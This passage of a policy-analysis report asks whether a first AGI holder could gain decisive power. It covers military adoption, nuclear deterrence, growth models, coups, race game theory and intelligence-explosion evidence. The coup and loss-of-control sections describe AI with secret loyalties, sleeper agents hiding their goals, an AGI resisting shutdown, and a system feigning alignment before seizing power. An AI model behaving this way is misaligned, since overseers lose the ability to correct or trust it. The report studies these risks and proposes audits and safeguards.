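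Turning a design into a weapon in service takes a long time. In Fearon's example, an AGI works out how to make drone swarms work. People still have to build the factories and settle many small production questions, and then the armed forces have to reorganise to use the drones. People in different parts of these organisations have different goals and information. If design takes two years and testing, production and training take eight, an AGI that finished the design in a day would shorten the process from ten years to about eight.

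Aschenbrenner's answer is an "industrial explosion" in which robots build the factories as well. This could remove much of the delay, but only if robots can do the work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from earlier general-purpose technologies that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. An AGI could replace some physical tests with simulations, but only where people already understand the physics well enough to trust the result.

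Mitre draws a similar lesson from the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. AGI might, for instance, change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, or whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. If a rival reorganised its forces to suit such a change before the first holder did, the rival could gain more from it.

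### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the clearest limit on conquest, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Pimpale (2026) explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that mutual assured destruction depends on each side having weapons that would survive the other's first strike. To escape the threat of retaliation, the first holder would have to destroy those weapons before their owner used them, or stop the ones that remained.

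Near-perfect performance would not be enough to reliably destroy a large arsenal. Suppose a defender has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of eliminating each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive. For a 95% chance that none survives, the attacker's chance of missing each warhead could be no more than about 1 in 4,000. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a single flaw shared by all the defender's forces would help the attacker against all of them, and a single mistake in the attack plan could save most of the warheads.

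Fearon thinks an AGI could not make such a strike reliable. The attack would involve an enormous number of steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, make some choices at random, or find ways to deliver weapons other than by missile. He cites a stronger claim by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that no computer could solve one part of the problem, which is combining data from many sensors into one accurate picture. Fearon concludes that even a state with a vastly superior army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give up its vital interests.

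Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence greatly, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon doubts that engineering will allow a perfect shield, and thinks a state that expected one would change its forces in response. The disagreement is partly about timing. Even a rival without AGI can build decoys and move its weapons, but it would have very little time to do so if the first holder built its defences within months.

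Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, think deterrence will probably survive AI. But they say that if AI did undermine it, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others (podcast summary, 80,000 Hours, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*).

An advantage too small for a safe first strike could still be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI will bring a decisive advantage, but they worry that AI will make it easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. A state that merely suspects its weapons have become vulnerable may prepare to launch them at the first ambiguous warning. Fearon also expects costly and risky arms races if AGI weakens existing forces. His argument offers little reassurance to states that have neither nuclear weapons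 nor a nuclear-armed ally willing to defend them. The first holder might be able to conquer or coerce many of them even if it could not conquer another nuclear power.

### Economic growth

A holder could also grow powerful without attacking anyone. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security observes that general-purpose technologies and long-run changes in economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. AGI could work in every industry at once. Forethought expects that systems that outperform human experts could generate trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced, though robots able to match people at every task would also require significant technical progress.

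In the discussion of Kokotajlo's review, one reader suggested an upper bound on what world domination requires. An AGI with resources equal to more than half the world's output could probably win by military force without exotic technology. A country that starts with a quarter of world output would have to triple its economy relative to everyone else's to reach half. If the rest of the world grows at 3% a year, this takes about 17 years at 10% annual growth and just under five years at 30%. Both rates are far above anything a rich country sustains today, and even five years would give rivals a long time to notice and respond.

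Growth also depends on chips, energy, raw materials and factories, many of them in other countries. Much of the supply chain for advanced chips lies outside both the United States and China, so each country would need foreign firms to cooperate, or years to replace them. Selling the technology abroad brings in money but also makes the customers more productive. Early gains could compound into a permanent lead, which RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, but that depends on how much of the benefit goes to others in this way.

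### Persuasion and prediction

An AGI might help its owner to influence people, understand opponents and plan ahead. Kokotajlo came to think a company would be more likely to gain power this way than by fighting a war against the US government. He imagined it taking over the government from inside, through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, "and maybe some skullduggery". In his usual version of this scenario, AI systems that the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company.

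The first holder's advantage would depend heavily on how well its AGI could predict what people will do, and Fearon describes some limits. If a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can know the choice before the toss. An AGI also couldn't say for certain whether the United States and China will go to war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. It might produce better probabilities, but this would be hard to check for events that happen only once. A holder might therefore trust its system's advice most in a crisis, when it had the least evidence that the advice was good.

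Fearon also points to mathematical limits on collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of mild conditions, and no amount of intelligence can change that. But the theorem hinders someone who wants a fair decision more than someone who wants obedience, because one of Arrow's conditions is that no single person dictates the result.

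Persuasion may be better suited to weakening a society than to running one. Fearon expects AGI to make it easier to spread distrust, which damages a government's ability to act, and notes that this is already happening with little help from AI. To take control, a holder would need to get many people to do particular things at the right time while its opponents tried to dissuade them. Fearon also expects individuals and small groups to acquire such tools, which could then harm the first holder's own country too.

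### Seizing power at home

All the routes so far treat the holder as one actor, but a company or state consists of people who may want different things. Forethought argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, stage a coup, including in an established democracy. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, whose refusal to cooperate could stop them. If AI systems replaced these people, that check would disappear. Forethought identifies three ways in which this could become dangerous:

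- **Loyalty to a leader.** An institution might openly deploy AI systems that obey its head. For example, the makers of military robots might train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system might appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If AI systems do most of the development, one generation could pass the hidden loyalty on to the next.
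- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use the strongest systems for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research.

These dangers reinforce one another, since someone with exclusive access to the most advanced AI could use it to hide a secret loyalty from auditors who had only weaker AI. Coup plotters would not need to control every armed unit, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

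Unlike conquest, a coup requires a lead over colleagues, auditors, courts and other people at home rather than over foreign rivals, so two countries with equally good AI could each be at risk. Forethought argues that the danger would be much greater with a single leading project, because nobody outside could check its work. Its report gives several reasons to expect fewer projects, including the rising cost of training and the possibility that a government will merge them for security. As the systems became more dangerous, the leaders of the remaining projects might also restrict their employees' access while keeping full access for themselves.

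The plan depends on institutions handing over important work to AI without adequate safeguards. Armed forces are usually cautious about new systems, and methods for detecting hidden loyalties will improve. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents", which conceal their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought thinks the deception that people can currently train into AI is basic and easy to discover. It expects caution to weaken in a war or an arms race, when leaders may see rushed deployment as the smaller risk.

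Forethought proposes that developers audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. It also proposes that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that nobody can command enough of it to stage a coup. A leader who is gaining power might remove some of these safeguards. Forethought still believes that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts early, partly because powerful people have a reason to support them when they don't know who would end up in control.

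### Blocking rival projects

A first holder could make its lead permanent by preventing anyone else from building AGI. The mildest methods are commercial. Forethought suggests a front-runner might buy up chips or lobby for rules that burden competitors. At the other extreme, a state with a decisive advantage could stop foreign AI programmes by threats or force. Aschenbrenner hopes instead for a bargain, made once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs, and they would agree not to build their own superintelligence.

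Rivals could sabotage the holder's project, or even attack its data centres, before it was strong enough to stop them. They could also combine their efforts. Kokotajlo doubted they would do this well, because he thought progress in AI depends heavily on a few exceptional people talking face to face, which is harder to share between countries than traded goods. He added that a successful coalition would be just another project that could gain a decisive advantage. That is true by his definition, but many governments sharing control of an AGI would be a very different outcome from one company or state controlling it alone.

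Even a successful ban would become harder to enforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that chips and training methods keep improving, so a given level of AI needs less and less equipment. Their point is about states that threaten to sabotage one another's projects, but it applies equally to a dominant holder. The holder might at first have to watch only a few enormous data centres, but later it would have to watch many smaller ones and perhaps networks of computers spread over several sites.

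### If the holder does not control its system

Every route so far depends on the AGI doing what its holder wants, which people who expect dominance assume it will. If it doesn't, it could use the same methods to pursue goals that its developers never intended. It could hack, persuade people, acquire resources and hold back competing projects. One of Mitre's five problems is an AGI that acts independently in the world and might resist being switched off.

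The speed that would give the holder a large lead also makes control harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point against the claim that an intelligence explosion would give the leader victory. They argue that the leader would have less time to test each system before its successor arrived. As an invented example, suppose a slow transition gives the leader a 20% chance of a large enough lead and, if it gets one, an 80% chance of keeping control. The chance of both is 16%. If a fast transition raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to 20%, the chance of both falls to 12%. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage from a fast transition therefore needs to estimate both probabilities.

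The holder might lose control of its AI without noticing. Forethought considers a system that only pretends to share its user's aims. Such a system might help someone carry out a coup and later take power for itself. By then the new ruler might have replaced the soldiers and officials who were likely to disobey, leaving fewer people who could stop the AI.

Less dramatic failures could also use up part of the lead. An AGI might do good scientific work but give unreliable strategic advice, and its owner would have to take the time to check everything before acting on it. Rivals would gain little from a complete loss of control, since the system would threaten them too. If they had stolen its weights, they might also lose control of their own copies.

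### Defence, sharing and time for safety

A holder that does keep control could use its advantage to protect people, for example by repairing weaknesses in hospitals' and power companies' software before attackers found them. It could also speed up medical research and economic growth. These benefits would reach more people if they arrived earlier, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge as an argument for haste. Kokotajlo suggested in 2019 that a project with a decisive advantage might refrain from taking over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Enforcing such a ban would still require the power to detect and stop other projects, so its fairness would depend on who decided which ones to authorise.

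A lead may be most valuable for the time it gives its holder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their systems' capability stays below the level they know how to handle. When testing shows that the next system would cross that level, they have to stop until safety research catches up. A developer with a twelve-month lead could pause for six months and still be ahead, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind unless its rivals paused too. During the pause, the holder could use its existing AI systems for safety research, provided it had good reason to trust their results.

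Each of these uses reduces the holder's lead. Sharing the technology helps others catch up, and rivals advance while the holder pauses for testing. A holder that wants to keep its options open may therefore postpone both, especially if it fears that the next project will be less careful.

Other countries would also have to trust its promises. A state with overwhelming power could offer guarantees and later withdraw them, and nobody could enforce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that states are more likely to start a preventive war when a rival cannot credibly commit to not using AGI against them. A holder could make its promise more believable by giving up some control early, for example by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres or placing some of its computing power under joint management. Kokotajlo now favours delaying superintelligence jointly. "AI 2040", a policy plan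 he co-wrote and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, proposes that the United States and China do this by being highly open with each other about their AI research.

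## Economic models of whether a lead grows or fades

Whether the leader in AI can pause for safety or share its technology without giving up too much of its advantage depends on how fast AI is improving and whether its lead would have grown or shrunk anyway.

Suppose two companies double the capability of their systems every four months, and one is four months ahead, so its system is twice as capable. That system then becomes good enough to do AI research, and the leader's doubling time falls to one month. The other company needs four more months to build a system that good. By then the leader has doubled its capability four times and is ahead by a factor of 16. If the follower now speeds up in the same way, the factor stays at 16, although the lead in time is still four months.

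In this example, neither company learns from the other and progress has no limit. If only three more doublings were possible, the leader would stop improving after three months. It would be eight times ahead when the follower began to accelerate in month four, and the follower would draw level in month seven. A follower that copied the leader's methods would catch up sooner. But a leader that earned money from its system and spent it on chips might pull further ahead.

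### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, puts these forces into one model. He uses it to find out when a lead becomes a decisive economic advantage, because feedback widens it faster than imitation and investment by rivals can close it. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- technology (*x*), or how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system supplies it
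- deployment (*z*), or how far the economy has put AI to work
- hardware (*h*), or the chips, data centres and energy available for running AI
- capital (*k*), or the amount of other machinery and buildings per person

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

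Δ*y* = 0.3 Δ*k* + 0.7 (Δ*x* + Δ*z*),

where 0.3 is roughly the share of income that has gone to owners of capital in developed economies for decades.

The gaps also affect one another. Once the initial advantage has faded, they change each year as follows:

- Δ*x* changes by *λx* Δ*x* + *β* Δ*z*
- Δ*z* changes by *λz* Δ*z* + *ρ* Δ*x*, minus a penalty if deployment outgrows the hardware
- Δ*h* changes by *λh* Δ*h* + *μ* Δ*y*

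The three *λ* terms describe how each gap would grow or shrink on its own. They are negative when imitation, saturated markets or construction by the follower narrow the gap. With *λx* at −0.14, for example, a technology gap halves in about five years if nothing else acts on it. A positive *λx* means that better AI speeds up the search for still better AI, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The other letters link one gap to another. *β* measures how much AI improves from the data produced by running it on real work. *ρ* measures how strongly better technology encourages businesses to use more of it, and *μ* measures how much extra income goes into more hardware.

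At the start, the leader gets 3, 6, 12 or 24 months of additional growth in technology, deployment and hardware. A "six-month advantage" in the model means six months of faster growth, whereas a six-month lead has so far meant a position six months ahead. At the top of Sytsma's range, two years of faster growth would put the leader about seven times ahead in technology alone.

### When the gap widens

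With plentiful hardware, the outcome depends on technology and deployment. Take a technology gap of 1. It pushes the deployment gap up by *ρ* a year, while erosion pulls that gap back down, and the two forces balance when the deployment gap reaches *ρ* divided by the size of *λz*. A deployment gap of that size can in turn sustain a technology gap of *βρ* / (*λx* × *λz*). If this is more than 1, the technology gap comes out of the loop larger than it went in. As long as both *λ* terms are negative, the lead therefore grows when

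*βρ* > *λx* × *λz*.

Sytsma illustrates this with invented scenarios. The products in the last two columns follow from his values.

| Scenario | *λx* | *λz* | *β* | *ρ* | *βρ* | *λx* × *λz* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0625 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0225 |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
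| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

In the scaling wall, rivals catch up quickly and the leader learns little from using its AI, so the lead fades. In the flywheel, rivals also copy the technology fairly quickly, but 0.81 is about twenty times 0.04, so the lead grows without an intelligence explosion. In the explosion scenario, *λx* is positive, so the lead grows even though learning from use is weak.

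The "stable gap" looks misnamed, because 0.08 is larger than 0.0225 and the lead should grow. It is stable only because hardware runs short. The leader then cannot use more AI than its data centres can run, so it learns only from the AI it has the hardware for, and it can expand only by spending its extra income on more. The condition for a growing lead becomes

*βμ* > *λx* × (*λh* + *μ*).

In the stable-gap scenario *λh* is −0.15 and *μ* is 0.05, so the left side is 0.01 and the right side 0.015. The lead shrinks, but its half-life is roughly 30 years, so it looks permanent over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. If the leader put slightly more of its income into hardware, raising *μ* from 0.05 to 0.065, the lead would start to grow. In the flywheel scenario the lead grows even when hardware is scarce (0.09 against 0.02), though much more slowly. A shortage of chips can therefore protect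 the follower at first and the leader later, if the leader can afford to build more and the follower can't.

Ordinary capital mostly affects the timing. Suppose the leader's technology and deployment gaps add up to 1. If investors respond at once, the leader's income is about 2.7 times the follower's. If they respond slowly, the leader's income starts at about twice the follower's and rises to 2.7 times as the leader builds up capital. Sytsma finds that when hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays a growing lead but cannot turn it into a shrinking one.

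### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AGI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. The lead fades in 20 to 24% of the runs, depending on the length of the initial advantage and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income per person was at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

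A longer initial advantage made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46% of runs after a three-month advantage and in 62% after a two-year one. The share of runs in which the lead faded hardly changed, because whether a lead fades depends on the feedbacks, not on its initial size.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) contained an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it mainly through spending on hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone, because hardware shortages usually limited the growth of deployment. In a shorter newsletter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took three years.

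These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his values, so they are not probabilities. He drew *λx* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means he assumed an intelligence explosion in about five runs in eight. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 5 or 6% of the other 1,500 or so. If an intelligence explosion were given a one-in-ten chance and all of Sytsma's other ranges stayed the same, about 13% of runs would be expected to reach a hundredfold gap instead of 51%.

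The ranges for *β* and *ρ* also favour a growing lead. Each runs from 0 to 1, so midpoint draws of 0.5 give a product of 0.25. When *λx* is negative, the product on the other side of the condition cannot exceed 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. Sytsma chose such wide ranges because there is no precedent for estimating these two effects, and he presents the results as what could happen under different assumptions. They help show which assumptions matter most, and *λx* matters far more than the rest.

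Sytsma derives its upper limit of 0.50 from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the extra progress counts towards general technology, and that rivals fail to pick up a quarter of the extra progress. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or 0.53. If rivals picked up 90% of the extra progress instead of 75%, the figure would be 0.21. The calculation also gives a fixed amount by which the gap grows each year, whereas *λx* is a rate of growth in proportion to the gap, so the two agree only when the gap is exactly 1.

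Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by acting once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, slows its research and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strong form of this policy prevented the gap in 93% of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier raised the latter figure to about 25%. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its strong form prevented the gap in 19% of the runs without an intelligence explosion and 1% of those with one. Sytsma represents each policy as a change in the model's numbers and does not explain how a country with a fifth of its rival's income per person could enforce it.

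The model leaves out alliances, trade in goods, changes of government policy and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. It also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its size and timing would change. A more serious simplification is that the strength of each feedback never changes. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further behind they fell, the lead might level off at a very large but finite size.

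### Can better software alone cause an explosion?

The evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research matters more than the rest of the RAND model. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI could speed up this research through better software, once AI systems can do all the research themselves.

Their argument depends on the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how little computation it takes to train a system of a given ability. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also roughly doubles research effort, because the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. This is the same kind of threshold as the one for *k* in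 Good's argument, but researchers can try to estimate *r* from data.

For example, suppose that the pace of discovery is proportional to research effort and that the first doubling takes six months. With *r* at 2, the next two doublings take about 4.2 and 3 months. If this pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into less than two years. That is impossible in practice, so some limit that the formula omits would have to stop it. With *r* at 0.5, the next two doublings take 12 and 24 months, so progress never accelerates.

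A rough way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the figures. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips a little more than threefold, so they assume that effort tripled each year. Estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency vary much more:

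| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Return *r* if effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training, large models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

The returns in the table are calculated from these estimates, and they fall on both sides of the threshold. Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. According to Sytsma, they estimate that automation could make software progress three to six times as fast, which would mean a doubling every one or two months instead of every six.

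*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, models the size of the initial jump in speed and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. It and the earlier paper rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and others. Sytsma took his upper limit for *λx* from Eth and Davidson. The three models all allow for an explosion, but because of this overlap they are not independent evidence for one.

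### The objection from computing power

Copies of an AI that do research would have to share chips with their experiments, which need a great deal of computing power. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a hundred but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

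How much this would slow them down depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computation, a hundredfold increase in researchers adds nothing unless computation also grows. If research output grows with the square root of both the number of researchers and the amount of computation, the same increase in researchers alone raises output tenfold. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of chips and labour, but their results were inconclusive.

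Eth and Davidson think researchers could find ways around both this problem and another one, that training a system from scratch takes months. In an online summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster as progress accelerates. But a developer can use each gain only once. If software becomes twice as efficient, a three-month training run can take six weeks, or it can still take three months and produce a better model.

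Better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas. In the usual one, capability equals software efficiency (*A*) multiplied by the computing power used in training (*T*), so better software always helps. In the other, which they call an extreme case, capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. They cite research by Hans Gundlach and others showing that past software improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones, which does not fit the first formula. A more hopeful explanation is that companies were buying more chips every year and so had reason to look for methods that worked best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for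 different methods.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe two feedback loops besides software, in which AI could improve chip technology and increase chip production. Cunningham and colleagues add another, in which a company with better AI earns more and can buy more computing power. These loops would relieve the shortage, but they depend on factories, power supplies and building permits. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

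### How strong the loop was by mid-2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI's role in its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how chatbots that supplied short pieces of code gave way to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's count, its AI, Claude, now writes about 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. The lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

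OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures all come from companies that sell such systems. They also measure activity more than progress, since an engineer who adds eight times as many lines of code does not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop was strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. On past data, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself when a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than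 its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

They then estimated the actual gain. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Towards the end, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required at least a ninefold gain.

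The staff's estimate is probably too high. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, this would be only 2 to 4% per point. Research output also rises by less than engineers' speed, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

Other assumptions suggest that the loop could already sustain itself. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% implied by the staff's estimate. That 9% is also an average, so the recent gain could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be 19% per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. Their conclusion that the loop was not yet strong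 enough to sustain itself is reasonable as a central estimate, but small changes in uncertain inputs can reverse it.

Two of the people who wrote the paper call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). They list several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more data. For example, there are no public figures on how much of their research budgets they spend running AI systems that do research.

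It may also be hard to tell from the pace of progress whether a company has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. Each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of systems if the number is above 1, but its effect dies away if the number is below 1. Progress can be rapid below the threshold if companies keep adding chips and staff, and slow just above it because the feedback has only begun to compound. A company could therefore have a self-reinforcing lead before its rivals, or even its own managers, saw any acceleration.

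### An explosion in some abilities and not others

Cunningham and colleagues also describe two ways an acceleration could be limited. One is that AI might be good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each need one unit of computation, and that AI can improve only the second. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that stage, the total would fall only from two units to one. Efficiency would double and then stop improving, unless AI also learned to improve the first stage. They expect such "growth spurts" to be common.

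An acceleration might also be confined to tasks in which a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and games. AI needs these skills to improve many algorithms, so the loop could keep running while AI made slower progress at work that is harder to check. A first holder might then be far ahead in software but only slightly ahead in manufacturing or medicine. The RAND model can't represent this case because in it a better system raises productivity throughout the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might also discover methods that improve AI in general.

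### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

If the acceleration did spread to the whole economy, the leading country might outgrow the others. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without breaking any international norms. Davidson explores scenarios in which one country ends up producing more than 99% of world output. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

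The scenarios depend on growth that keeps speeding up. If the leader and everyone else grow along the same path, with the leader a year ahead, steady growth leaves their relative sizes unchanged. Accelerating growth makes the same one-year lead a larger and larger gap in size, as in the example of the two companies. To go from a quarter of world output to half, a country must triple its output relative to the rest of the world's. A one-year lead is enough for that once economies double about every eight months. Going from a quarter to 99% takes a factor of nearly 300, which would require economies to double about every six weeks.

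Software can perhaps improve that fast, but an economy also has to produce food, buildings and machines. To double its output every six weeks, it would have to build as many new factories in six weeks as it already has.

The leader would also have to stay ahead long enough. Trade gives other countries access to its products, and its methods may leak. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI did all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the research team. That would greatly weaken one of the main forces that erode a lead in the RAND model. Rivals could still study the leader's products or make the same discoveries themselves.

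The same reader thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Forethought explicitly sets aside military intervention.

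## How rivals would act if they expected a winner

Other countries would probably notice if one country was on course to outgrow them all. They could speed up their own projects, skip safety tests or attack the leader's data centres even before anyone had built an AGI. They would only have to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first holder stood to win a great deal. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated the danger to the United States if China reached AGI first. Some options would have helped American AI but made a crisis less stable. How seriously participants considered them depended on what they thought the first mover would gain.

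Researchers have used game theory to work out how rivals would act if they expected a winner. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

### How knowing more about rivals can add to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. That team's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

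Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but it also spoils one in a hundred of the races it would have won anyway. That loss is also half a point, so the team gains nothing. With five teams, each would win only one race in five, so a team has less to lose by taking risks.

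A team that knows it is weak also has little to lose, and cuts its safety further than a strong team would. When every team's capability is public, how careful the leader can be depends on how far ahead it is. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can have a safety level of at most 0.3. If it were more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues find that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. They also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement. The danger in their model comes from the assumption that a team can always move faster by giving up safety. If skill counts for much more, with *µ* at 10 instead of 2, the 42% in the table falls to about 10%.

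### Accelerate or wait

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone is racing. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when countries would choose to race at all. They call their model "mathematically neutral" because they take no position on how large the benefits and risks are.

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

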